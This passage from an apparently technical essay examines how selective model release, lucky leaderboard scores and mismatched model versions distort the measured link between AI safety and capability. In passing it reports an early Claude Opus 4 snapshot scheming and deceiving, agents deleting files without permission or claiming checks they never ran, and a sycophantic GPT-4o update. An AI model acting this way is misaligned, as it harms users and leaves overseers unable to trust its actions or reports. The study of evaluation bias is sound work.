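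Choosing on safety alone lowers the correlation by the same amount but also cuts the slope by more than half. A weak variant has low expected safety, so it gets released only if its u is high. A very capable variant can get released with a u of zero or below. The term that the analyst left out is therefore large at low capability and small at high capability, which flattens the line. (Fund families that chose on total return, as Evans found they did, were making this kind of choice, since a fund's return corresponds to S.)

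For the sum, C + S, the covariance with C is 1 + 0.60 = 1.60 and the variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.60 = 3.20, so p is 1.60/√3.20, or 0.894. By symmetry, q is the same. Both the slope and the correlation drop to 0.18.

Selecting on the sum distorts the relation so much because a high score on one quantity can make up for a low score on the other. A variant with a capability of −1 needs a safety score above +1 to be released, while a variant with a capability of +2 can have a safety score as low as −2. This is Berkson's paradox, which the statistician Joseph Berkson described in 1946 using hospital patients. Either of two diseases can put someone in hospital, so diseases unrelated in the general population can look related among patients. If capability and safety were unrelated across all variants, releasing the half with the highest sums would produce a correlation of −0.47 among the released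 models.

### Other release rules

The distortion grows as developers release a smaller share of their variants. If they released only the top quarter by the sum, the correlation among released models would be almost exactly zero. If they released only the top tenth, it would be −0.19, and an analyst would conclude that more capable models tend to be less safe, even though the more capable variants tend to be safer among all those trained.

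An analyst can't assume that the line relating safety to capability is undistorted just because developers care mostly about capability. If developers weight capability three times as heavily as safety and release the top half of their models, the slope falls from 0.60 to 0.33 and the correlation falls to 0.26.

Developers may also set separate minimums for safety and capability instead of adding the scores. If a variant must be above average on both, 35% of the pool passes, and the slope and correlation among the released variants are both 0.36. If developers instead released the top 35% by the sum, both would be about 0.07. Separate minimums distort the relation less because a high capability score can't make up for a low safety score.

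One release rule would even raise the correlation. If developers released only the half of variants with the highest u, those that were safest for their capability, the slope would stay at 0.60. But the correlation would rise to 0.78, because removing the low values of u would leave the models closer to the line.

### Benchmarks that look independent of capability

A researcher who sees only the released models could therefore misjudge the benchmark. In the illustration, someone who tested every variant would find a correlation of 0.60 and might worry about safetywashing. Someone who tested only the released half, chosen by the sum of the two scores, would find 0.18. Ren and colleagues treated correlations under 40% as low, so by their standard the same benchmark would seem to measure something distinct from capability.

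Choosing on capability alone produces a milder version of the same mistake, since 0.41 is barely above that threshold. The slope is more informative here. If the slope is steep and the correlation modest, extra capability still brings a lot of extra safety, and the correlation may be low partly because the sample contains only strong models. But comparing rank orders, as Ren and colleagues did, doesn't measure the slope.

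### An unusually safe peer group

The fitted line also sets the standard each model has to meet. In the illustration, the line for the released models is S = 0.66 + 0.28C when selecting models by safety and S = 0.58 + 0.18C when selecting them by the sum. The table shows the safety score each line predicts.

| Capability | All variants | Released on safety alone | Released on capability plus safety |
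|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.60 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 0.95 |

A released model with a capability of 0 and a safety score of 0.40 has a residual of +0.40 when compared with all variants, so it is safer than its capability predicts. Its residual is −0.26 when compared only with models selected for release by safety, and −0.18 when compared only with models selected by the sum of safety and capability. The model looks less safe than expected in these two comparisons because developers did not release its less safe peers.

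Leaving out unreleased variants raises the safety standard most for weak models. At a capability of −1, the line is about 1 point higher than it would be with every variant included, which is one standard deviation of safety. At a capability of 2, the line barely changes if developers choose which variants to release based on safety. If they choose based on the sum of safety and capability, the line is 0.25 too low there, which raises the strongest models' residuals. A small open model from a university could therefore have a poor residual and a large company's best model a good one, even if both received the same amount of safety work.

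When developers choose which models to release based on the sum of safety and capability, a straight line also hides that safety falls as capability rises among the weaker released models. The average safety of released models falls from 1.30 at a capability of −1 to 0.64 at 0 and a low of about 0.53 near 0.5, then rises to 1.20 at 2. The line doesn't show the initial fall because only about 2% of variants with a capability of −1 are released, so they have little influence on the fit.

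### Choosing within one company

Selection in the illustration is harsher than in ordinary practice in one respect, because it applies a single cutoff to the whole industry's variants. Each company actually chooses among its own variants, which usually resemble each other more than they resemble a rival's models.

Suppose that differences between variants of the same company make up a fifth of the total variance in both capability and safety, and that the correlation is 0.60 within companies as well as between them. Each company tests ten variants and releases the one with the highest sum. The winner of ten has about 66% less variance than a variant picked at random, so k is 0.656, but it now applies to only a fifth of the variance:

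Cov(C, S) = 0.60 − 0.2 × 0.656 × 0.80 = 0.495

Var(C) = 1 − 0.2 × 0.656 × 0.80 = 0.895

The slope is 0.495/0.895, or 0.55, which is hardly different from 0.60. If half the variance were within companies, the slope would be 0.46.

The line still moves up. When a fifth of the variance is within companies, the line is too high by 0.23 at a capability of +1, 0.28 at 0 and 0.32 at −1. This lowers nearly every residual by a similar amount, so few rankings change. Routine best-of-ten selection therefore probably makes the industry's typical safety look better than it is, but has little effect on the slope. Distortions as large as those in the first table would require companies to abandon whole projects, so that some kinds of model are missing from the sample.

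### What developers look at when they choose

Companies rarely publish the rules they use to choose among candidates, but several recent cases show some of what goes into the decision.

User preference clearly matters. According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors' feedback on codenamed models can "directly influence which models move forward". A tested model gets a public score only if it also meets its company's own criteria for release, which Arena doesn't list. Arena sells evaluations, so it has a reason to exaggerate the influence of votes. But Meta built a version of Llama 4 Maverick specifically to please voters, so at least one company took their votes seriously.

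OpenAI (2025) gave a more detailed account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users. Before launch, the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Its safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and it had no launch test for sycophancy.

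There is also a documented case of a candidate doing badly on safety. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived at such high rates that Apollo advised against releasing it, even inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. Although Anthropic disclosed the snapshot's behavior, a regression over released models will not include the snapshot.

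Governments also test candidate models for safety. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports on alignment evaluations of two released Claude models and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Outsiders can therefore have safety results before a release, though this doesn't show that the results changed Anthropic's decision.

On capability, Cohere's internal comparison of its two Aya Vision 32B variants comes about as close as any public evidence to showing a company choosing between finished variants based on benchmark scores.

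These cases suggest that companies require some minimum level of safety and then choose mainly on capability and users' preferences. How much this lowers the slope depends on how many variants the minimum excludes. If it excludes only the least safe 5% of the pool and developers release everything else, the slope in the illustration falls from 0.60 to 0.52. If it excludes the least safe half, the slope falls to 0.28. No company has published the share of its candidates that fail, so it is hard to say which figure is closer, but 0.28 would mean that companies discard half of their finished variants.

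Choosing which variants to release by users' preferences could push the line in the other direction. Suppose users' votes correlate at 0.60 with capability and not at all with safety. More capable variants should normally be safer, so the popular variants would be less safe than their capability predicts. Flattery could have this effect. Releasing the more popular half would then produce a line of S = −0.37 + 0.78C, which is steeper than the true line and lower for every model with a capability below about 2. Most released models would be compared with unusually unsafe peers. This seems a real possibility for tests of sycophancy, given what happened with GPT-4o.

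The direction of the error may therefore differ across benchmarks. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a safety index that covered 56 models at launch, and the company plots it against its measure of general intelligence. The index combines five evaluations and rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering similar harmless ones. It currently covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Developers are especially likely to hold a variant back over such harms, so unreleased models are more likely to flatten the plotted relation between safety and capability here than on a test of bias or sycophancy, which Artificial Analysis has left for future versions.

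A developer's choice of which variant to release can affect results even on benchmarks the developer never used. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 frontier models in 904 scenarios, covering 37 behaviors that range from honesty to scheming, and found a general alignment factor behind much of the variation. If the behaviors are correlated, a company that rejects a variant for deceiving people will also tend to remove variants that do badly in other ways, including on tests that nobody has written yet. However, the factor was measured only in released models. If companies choose which models to release based on overall alignment, the behaviors will be less correlated among those models than among all variants, so the general factor could be stronger across all variants than the study found.

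### Arena's alignment ranking

Arena's Alignment Index, released on October 8, 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people used AI agents for real work. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. Arena reported that alignment had improved from one model generation to the next, but that even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran.

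The improvement across generations may have come from better training, from capability bringing some safety with it, or from companies becoming more selective about which models they release. In the illustration, models released on safety alone average 0.80 on safety if developers release the top half and about 1.75 if they release the top tenth. Stricter selection could therefore raise the safety of released models by almost one standard deviation even if the average safety of variants in training did not change. Users would still benefit, because they only use released models.

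For its general agent leaderboard, Arena randomly assigns a model to each session. It then estimates how much each model changes the outcome, compared with a mixture of the models, using signals such as whether the agent carries out a user's corrections. Random assignment prevents a model from scoring higher merely because it attracts easier tasks or more patient users, but it doesn't correct for selection in which models enter the pool.

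It is unclear whether private variants get an alignment score. Arena's policy promises developers the results of private tests but doesn't specify which scores those include. Some signs suggest that private testing extends to agents. The April 2026 policy described how Arena picks models for battles, and a newer version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, applies the same rules to agent mode. In the November 22 ranking of coding agents in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), two of Google's Gemini 4 models were labeled "Preliminary", which the policy uses for scores based on votes from before a model's release. But the label could mean something simpler on the agent board, such as too few sessions, and Arena's explanation of codenamed models mentions only battles. Developers may therefore be able to choose variants by alignment score, but this is not yet confirmed.

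If unreleased models can distort the relation between safety and capability, the effect would show up wherever someone compares alignment with ability. Arena lists alignment next to coding among its agent rankings, so the comparison is tempting, and a company could easily check both scores before picking a variant. The coding ranking had grown to 69 models by late November, but an analyst relying on the October alignment scores could use 27 at most. With so few models, a measured correlation of 0.18 has a 95% interval from about −0.21 to 0.52. That would rule out a correlation of 0.60, but it couldn't distinguish the 0.18 that results from choosing variants on the sum of the two scores from the 0.41 that results from the other two rules.

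Arena's listing rules narrow the sample further. The newer policy allows only first-party foundation models that are generally available to the global public. The leaderboard therefore leaves out models that are in use but offered in only one country or only to invited customers.

### When released models are enough

Someone choosing among models on the market has a good reason to ignore unreleased variants, because no customer can use them. If the question is how safe a model is compared with other released models of the same ability, adding unreleased variants to the reference population would give the wrong answer. An investor comparing funds that are open today is in much the same position.

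This is a strong argument, and for two models of equal capability it settles the matter. The difference between two residuals is

(S₁ − S₂) − b(C₁ − C₂),

so if the capabilities are equal, the slope drops out and the safer model wins whichever line the analyst uses. A shift of the whole line, like most of the effect of best-of-ten selection within companies, also cancels.

The slope of the line affects how two models compare when their capabilities differ. Suppose a strong model has a capability of 2 and a safety score of 1.20, and a weak model has a capability of 0.20 and a safety score of 0.50. The strong model's residual is 0 and the weak model's is +0.38 on the line for all variants. The residuals are +0.25 and −0.12 on the line for models released on the sum of capability and safety, so the order reverses. Both orders are correct because each line describes a different group of models.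 The weak model is safer than most variants that developers produce at its capability level, but less safe than the line predicts for released models at that level.

Even the buyer's comparison is accurate only if the line fits the data. When developers choose which models to release by the sum of safety and capability, released models with a capability of −1 average 1.30 on safety, but the straight line predicts 0.40. A typical model at that capability would therefore get a residual of +0.90. An analyst can fix this without data on unreleased models by fitting a curve, or by comparing each model only with others of similar capability if there are enough of them. The sample also needs to include all the released models or a fair selection of them.

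The argument fails once someone uses the line to explain or predict. A forecaster who reads the slope of 0.18 as the effect of capability would expect a more capable generation of models to be only slightly safer, but a developer training new variants should expect safety to rise by 0.60 per point of capability. The argument also fails when someone judges how good a company is at safety training, because the company may have released one safe variant and shelved nine unsafe ones.

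The distortion also matters to a company that grades its own candidates against published scores. A variant with a capability of −1 and a safety score of 0 is 0.60 points safer than the average variant of that capability, so its training has gone well. But it falls 0.40 points below the line for models released on the sum of their capability and safety scores, and a safety team using that line might abandon a method that works. A regulator who wants to know whether the variant would be as safe as comparable models already on the market should use the published line, and would be right to worry about the shortfall.

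## How inflated or mismatched scores distort one model's safety residual

Even if no model were missing from the reference population, errors in the published scores would still distort the residuals. Suppose a model's published capability score is d higher than its true score, while its safety score is accurate. The line then predicts too much safety, and the residual is

S − (a + b(C + d)) = S − (a + bC) − bd,

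which is b·d lower than it should be. (In a population of a few dozen models, one inflated score barely moves the line itself.)

In the earlier illustration, luck added 11 points to the winning variant's Arena rating. If Arena ratings are the capability score and those of released models have a standard deviation of 50 points, d is 11/50, or 0.22 standard deviations. With a slope of 0.6, the residual falls by 0.6 × 0.22, or about 0.13 standard deviations of the safety score. Another developer might test only one model, equally capable and safe, and release it. That model's rating would have no such error on average, so it would look safer for its capability than the first developer's model.

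This error is small for a single model. If capability and safety have a correlation of 0.6, residuals have a standard deviation of 0.8, so a model in the middle of a ranking of 30 would drop about two places. If the analyst wants to measure general ability but voters also reward style, the 27-point overestimate from the earlier illustration lowers the residual by 0.32.

Private testing distorts residuals only if it inflates some developers' ratings more than others'. If it added 11 points to every rating, the fitted line would shift with the models and no residual would change. If it added 11 points to half the models, chosen at random, their residuals would be about 0.07 too low and the others' about 0.07 too high. Equal inflation is unlikely because some developers test far more variants than others.

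The error also reverses when more capable models behave worse, as they did in the blackmail scenarios of Wang and colleagues. If the slope were −0.44, equal to the correlation in those scenarios, the same 11 points of luck would raise the residual by about 0.10, making the developer that tested more variants look safer.

### When luck inflates the safety score

An error in the safety score is not multiplied by b when the residual is calculated. Suppose a developer tests ten variants on the same 200 questions, and each variant would behave safely on 80% of questions in the long run. Each score then has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the best of the ten scores is about 2.2 points too high on average. If safety scores across released models have a standard deviation of 10 points, this error is 0.22 standard deviations and raises the residual by 0.22,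 whereas a capability error of the same size lowers it by 0.13.

A developer might also choose a variant using both scores. The table assumes that all variants are equally capable and safe, that the errors on the two tests are independent, and that choosing on either score alone would inflate that score by 0.22.

| What the developer maximizes | Error in capability | Error in safety | Error in residual |
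|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | +0.22 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Safety | 0 | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Capability plus safety | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.06 |
| Safety minus 0.6 × capability | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.26 |

Choosing the variant with the highest sum of safety and capability scores inflates both scores a little, and the two errors partly cancel in the residual. Choosing the variant with the highest residual distorts the residual most, because it favors a variant that was lucky on safety and unlucky on capability. There is no public evidence that any developer does this, but a company that made capability-adjusted safety an internal target would do it without intending to mislead anyone.

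The few documented cases suggest that companies mostly set a minimum for safety and then choose on capability and users' preferences. If so, the first row is the closest match. The safety scores would still be slightly inflated, because some variants pass the minimum only by luck.

### One inflated benchmark among several

The effect shrinks if the inflated benchmark is only one part of the capability score. If that benchmark has weight w, the residual falls by w·b·d, where d is measured in units of the combined score.

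Ren and colleagues combined twelve benchmarks. If all twelve had equal weight, an error of 0.22 on one of them would raise the average by 0.018. The average's standard deviation across models is about 0.84 when the first component explains 70.8% of the variance, which is smaller than a single benchmark's. The error would therefore raise the capability score by 0.022 standard deviations and lower the residual by 0.013, a tenth of the effect when Arena is the whole capability score.

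Combining benchmarks doesn't dilute luck in the same way if the developer chose its variant by the combined score, because that choice favors variants that were lucky on the combined score itself. Most of that luck may come from the smallest benchmark. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* examines a score that gives equal weight to GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, and MMLU, with 14,042. Sampling variance is inversely proportional to the number of questions, so GSM8K contributed about 91% of the combined score's sampling variance.

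This also makes variants look more alike than they are. In the small model family mentioned earlier, combined scores had a correlation of 0.46, but the correlation was about 0.90 when all the questions, most of them from MMLU, were pooled. An analyst who used 0.90 to estimate the luck in the winner's combined score would underestimate it by more than half.

### A point that describes no model

A different error arises when the capability score comes from one variant and the safety score from another, so that the pair describes no actual model. Suppose the line is S = 0.6C. Variant A has a capability score of 0.5 and a safety score of 0.3, and variant B has 1.0 and 0.6. Both lie on the line, so their residuals are zero. An analyst who combines A's capability score with B's safety score gets a residual of +0.30, and one who combines B's capability score with A's safety score gets −0.30.

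Anyone who paired the Arena rating of the experimental Llama 4 Maverick with safety tests of the downloadable version would have plotted one variant's capability against another's safety. The same mistake is possible with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In December 2024, a version called o3-preview scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, and 88% with much more computing power. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

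OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that users would get less computing power than the preview had used. It also said the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. These disclosures explain why the scores differ, but they don't help an analyst who finds "o3: 76%" in an old table.

The error could be large. If ARC-AGI-1 were the whole capability score and models' results on it had a standard deviation of 20 points, using 76% in place of 41% would lower the residual by 0.6 × 35/20, or 1.05. That is about eight times the effect of 11 lucky Arena points. If ARC-AGI-1 were one of twelve benchmarks in the score, the same substitution would still lower the residual by about 0.10.

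A similar gap appeared on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, OpenAI reported that a prerelease version had solved more than 25% of the problems, while Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model. The set of problems changed between the two tests, so the difference in model version may explain only part of the gap.

At its highest reasoning setting, the released o3 answered only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right. Easier tasks tended to finish first, so the 82% reflects survivorship bias among the tasks within a single score. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard.

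### What developers disclose about the version they tested

Some developers disclose that they tested a model slightly different from the one they released. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that all its evaluations used a "near-final release checkpoint", a version saved just before the end of training. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results for the final checkpoint unless otherwise noted, although outside testers received an early one.

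Grok 4.20 also has a single-agent mode and a multi-agent mode. xAI ran most of its safety tests on the single agent. It reported no honesty result for the multi-agent mode because the test's special instructions interfere with those each agent already has. Where xAI tested both modes, the results sometimes differed. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.19 for the single agent and 0.26 for the multi-agent mode. An analyst who took capability from the multi-agent mode and honesty from the single agent would be combining scores from two systems, even though both are called Grok 4.20.

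Mismatched scores are harder to avoid with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. The two have identical weights, but Fable 5.1, the general release, has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) puts both in one column of its capability summary. Many of the capability results come from Fable 5.1, while the main safety and alignment results come from Mythos 5.1.

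On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. That gap is only about twice its standard error, so its size is uncertain. Anthropic states which configuration it used in each section, and the summary gives both Terminal-Bench scores, so a careful reader can tell the two models' results apart.

Even a correctly labeled score can describe more than one model. When a safeguard blocks Fable 5.1, an older Claude model may take over. In one set of programming tests, this happened at least once in 72% of runs, though it affected fewer than 1% of turns. Anthropic also ran a smaller version of its alignment audit with these handovers switched on, and behavior was slightly worse on several measures. The smaller audit is the better match for someone who wants to know how safe Fable 5.1 is in use.

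The reported setup can also be wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its system card for the previous pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the card described a grading change that the runs behind the published scores did not yet include (Anthropic, 2026).

A reported score can differ from the released model's score even when nobody chose a flattering number. *ConvMemory v2* (2026) presents a small tool for searching past conversations and reports an average score over five training runs. Nobody saved the models from those runs, so the downloadable model comes from a separate run and may score higher or lower than that average.

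Some developers deliberately choose the worst-looking result. Abraham and Bucknall report in *Silent Updates* (2026) that some dangerous-capability figures for Claude Opus 4.7 are the highest across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest figure is sensible when estimating how much harm a model could do. But if an analyst treats it as a safety score, counting more dangerous knowledge as less safe, Opus 4.7 will look worse than a rival whose developer tested only the final version.

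Outsiders often can't tell which version a score belongs to. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could request, and none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they received was the one in the safety report. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't connect these names to the dated versions customers can request, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in nineteen months, so an analyst who ran a safety test a year after a capability test could easily have tested a different model under the same name.

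Test results can also depend on which company hosts the model. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to GPT-5 by default, which OpenAI's own service does not. In safety tests run through Azure, the filter's effect would be attributed to the model. Abraham and Bucknall relied on what outsiders can see, so their findings don't show how often the tested and served models differ. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) does record one developer that ran its final safety tests on the released version.

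Differences in prompting can distort scores in a similar way, even when the model stays the same. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared two small models on school science questions. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no worked examples, and trailed by 16.6 points when it contained two. A table that mixed the two settings could therefore contain errors far larger than the chance gain from picking the best-scoring variant.

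### How noise flattens the line

Errors that are random across models don't favor any developer, but they still bias the slope. If true capability has a variance of V and the errors have a variance of E, the fitted slope is on average

b × V / (V + E).

Errors in the capability scores spread the points out sideways without changing their safety scores, so the same rise in safety extends over a wider range of capability and the fitted line is flatter. According to *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), the slope keeps about 90% of its true value when the standard deviation of the errors is a third of that of the true scores, and 50% when the two are equal. Random errors in the safety scores add scatter but don't flatten the line.

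Noise from Arena's votes has little effect on the slope. With an error of 10 points and a true spread of 50, a slope of 0.60 falls to 0.58. But if the analyst wants to measure general ability, anything else that moves the rating, including style, counts as error. If the error variance E is a third of the true variance V, the same slope falls to 0.45.

The adjustment then removes only three quarters of the advantage that capability gives. A model with a capability of 2 and a safety score of 1.20 lies on the true line, but the flattened line predicts 0.90, so the model gets a residual of +0.30. A model at −2 that also lies on the true line gets −0.30. Strong models therefore look safer than they should for their capability and weak ones less safe, which is the pattern residualization is meant to remove.

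Uneven private testing can add to this. If a random half of the models gained 11 points by luck, the slope would fall only from 0.60 to 0.59. If the stronger half gained them instead, the ratings would spread out and the slope would fall to 0.55. The second case may be closer to the truth, since the companies with the strongest models can usually afford the most testing.

There seems to be no published estimate of this flattening for safety residuals, but an example from another field shows that it can be large. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) reanalyzed data on how people react to speeches, using an algorithm's estimate of how closely each speech's language was associated with women's topics. Correcting for errors in that estimate raised most of the measured slopes by 50–100%. A capability score built from twelve benchmarks is probably less noisy than the algorithm's estimate.

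Noise in either score also shrinks the correlation between them. Li and Ni define reliability as the share of the variation in a score that would reappear if one repeated the measurement. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If capability has a reliability of 0.75 and safety 0.80, a true correlation of 0.50 shows up as 0.39. That is just under the 40% that Ren and colleagues treated as low, so a safety benchmark can appear independent of capability partly because its scores are noisy.

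Dividing by the same square root should restore the true correlation, but only if the reliabilities are well estimated. When Li and Ni tried this on two measures of how hard images are to classify, they got impossible correlations, above 1, in 70 of 100 groups of images. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, where a small error in the estimate can change the result greatly.

### Counting siblings as separate models

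Adding models reduces the chance error in the fitted line, but a new model adds less information if it is closely related to one already in the sample. Models from the same company often share training data, safety methods and a base model, so their residuals tend to be similar.

A large model family can also shift the fitted line toward its own scores. Suppose the eight Qwen 1.5 models among Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models were all 0.50 safer than the true line predicts and were spread evenly over the capability range. They would raise the fitted line by 8/26 × 0.50, or about 0.15. The Qwen models' residuals would then average +0.35 instead of +0.50, and every other model's residual would fall by 0.15.

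The usual formula for standard errors ignores these relationships. Consider 30 models from six companies, five from each, with a correlation of 0.5 between the residuals of any two models from the same company. That correlation is plausible, given how strongly the developer's identity was associated with adjusted safety in the study by Wang and colleagues. The variance of the average residual is then

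1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3

times what the formula gives for unrelated models. For estimating the height of the line, the 30 models are worth only ten unrelated ones, and the confidence interval should be about 1.7 times as wide.

The slope is less affected if each company releases models of very different ability. The usual estimate of its variance is too small by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.5 × r, where r is the correlation in capability between models from the same company. If r is 0.5, the interval should be 1.4 times as wide as the usual one. If every company sells a similar range of small and large models, r is near zero and the usual interval is about right.

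In other fields the correction can be much larger. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) studied hundreds of thousands of lines of code from just over a hundred projects. Once the analysis accounted for similarities within each project, the confidence intervals became 2.4 to 19 times as wide, and only six of fifteen effects remained statistically significant. The correction for a safety regression should be closer to the 1.4 and 1.7 above, because an AI company contributes only a handful of models, while each project contributed thousands of lines on average.

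Grouping models by company still misses some relationships, because one company may build its model on another's published weights. Biologists and linguists handle the same problem with species and languages by including a family tree in the analysis. Shared ancestry accounted for about 74% of the variation between plant species in an example from *Meta-analysis with the glmmTMB R package* (2026). In *Computational Typology* (2025), grouping languages into families brought most of the improvement in fit, and adding the full tree brought a smaller one. If the same is true of AI models, grouping by company would deal with most of the problem, but another company's fine-tuned copy of Llama would still count as unrelated to Meta's original.

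## How the bias can be detected, bounded and reduced

The simplest way to take luck out of a score is to retest the released model on data that wasn't used to choose it. Evans's age and ticker-date filters do this for funds by dropping returns from before a fund opened. Arena can do the same by collecting new votes after a release.

### Fresh votes after release

Arena used to announce a privately tested model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so all of those votes could have come from the private test. In its 2025 reply to the audit, Arena proposed a "provisional" label that would stay on until 2,000 new votes arrived, but only for developers that had tested more than 10 variants at once. In the earlier illustration, luck adds about 9 points to the score of the best of 10 variants and 11 to that of the best of 27, so a developer that tested 10 would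 have avoided the label while getting most of the bias that one testing 27 would get.

Arena's April 2026 policy is broader but vaguer. It treats the score of every privately tested model as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" arrive after release, no matter how many variants the developer tried. It doesn't specify how many votes are enough, and a newer version of the policy has the same wording.

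Neither version specifies whether the private votes stay in the score once the label comes off. If they stay, new votes reduce the bias from luck but don't remove it. For the best of 27 variants, with 1,200 private votes and 1,200 new ones, dropping the private votes removes a bias of about 5.5 points but raises the typical error from about 9 points to 10. Dropping them still seems better for comparing developers, because the bias favors whoever tested the most variants.

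Arena could also measure the bias by comparing each model's private score with a score based only on votes cast after its release. In the illustration, the average drop is 11 points, but it varies by about 13 points from one model to the next, so one model's drop would be weak evidence of bias. The average drop over ten models would have a standard error of about 4 points, so a bias of 11 points would usually be detectable. Outsiders can't currently make this comparison because Arena appears to remove private battles from the data it shares.

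New votes correct only the score of the model that receives them. The variants the developer held back remain missing from the reference population, so the fitted line can still have the wrong slope.

### Holding back some of the questions

A benchmark with fixed questions gets no new votes, so someone has to keep some questions out of the selection. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this for a procedure similar to best-of-N selection, in which a program tries many prompts on one model and keeps the one that scores best. The winner's curse works the same way for prompts as for trained variants.

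The SIREN method begins after the search has ended. The analyst freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes a set of questions that the search never used. The analyst uses a random half of the questions to set each prompt's weight and the other half to compute the scores to report, then repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results.

Zhang and colleagues compared SIREN with the usual practice of reporting the best prompt's score on all the questions. They tested both on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using eleven open-weight models, two search methods and four search budgets. Depending on the subject and search method, the usual practice gave average scores 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, while SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of it. For mathematics with random search, the usual practice correctly showed whether the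 tuned prompt beat the default in only 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for SIREN.

These results overstate the role of luck because their reference value is the score expected under SIREN's own rule. That rule weights each prompt by e raised to the power of its score, rather than picking the best one. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a prompt that gets 40% of questions right has only about a tenth more weight than one that gets 30%. The reference value is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist, and the best prompt may really be 3 points better than that.

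When Zhang and colleagues compared each method's estimate with the fresh-data score of the candidate it chose, the average errors were 0.22 points for the usual practice and 0.24 for SIREN. By this measure, both methods got the comparison with the default prompt right in 165 of 176 cases. As in the dispute over the Arena simulation, the disagreement is about whether to count a real difference between the winner and the average candidate as bias. Zhang and colleagues' controlled simulations show that the winner's curse grows with the number of candidates, but it was small on MMLU-Pro.

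SIREN requires the shortlist to be final before the reporting questions are used. A developer could meet that condition if an outside evaluator kept half of a safety benchmark secret until the developer had named the variant it would release. In the earlier example of ten equally safe variants tested on the same 200 questions, luck made the best score 2.2 points too high. Choosing a variant using 100 questions and reporting its score on the other 100 would remove that bias but raise the standard error of the reported score from 2.8 to 4.0 points.

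Xu and colleagues showed that an analyst can correct a winning score without holding back any tasks. Their method redraws the tasks at random and re-ranks the models, as described earlier. To check it, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73 across 14 benchmarks. In simulations of SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores, it reduced the error from 1.41 points to 0.21. They warn that the method may overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

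In the redrawn rankings, the two models tied for the lead on SWE-bench Verified each came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-place model came first in 26%. Xu and colleagues placed 13 of the 173 entries in a leading group that the benchmark can't reliably put in order.

The method requires every candidate's result on every task. A developer has those results for its private variants and could use them to correct the winner's score, but outsiders can't do this because they see only the winner.

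### How many hidden variants a lead can withstand

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, published in September 2026, Chen Yang and Jun Chen take an outsider's position and calculate how many variants a developer could have hidden before its lead over a particular rival stopped being good evidence. They don't estimate how many it actually hid. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal took a similar approach to published research in 1979, when he asked how many unpublished studies with no effect would cancel out a published finding.

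The calculation starts by dividing the lead by its standard error. If a developer tested only one model and that model is no better than the rival, a lead of more than 1.645 standard errors has a 5% chance of arising by luck. Now suppose the developer tested k variants, none of them truly better than the rival. A large lead is most likely if all the variants are exactly as good as the rival, so Yang and Chen use that as the worst case. The chance that the best variant leads by more than m is then

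E[1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ))ᵏ],

where scores are in units of one model's standard error, ρ is the correlation between the variants' errors, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. G is the luck that all the variants' leads have in common, including the rival's own good or bad luck. For a given G, the rest of each variant's luck is independent, so raising Φ to the power k gives the chance that all k leads stay below m. Subtracting that from one gives the chance that at least one exceeds m, and E averages the result over the possible values of G.

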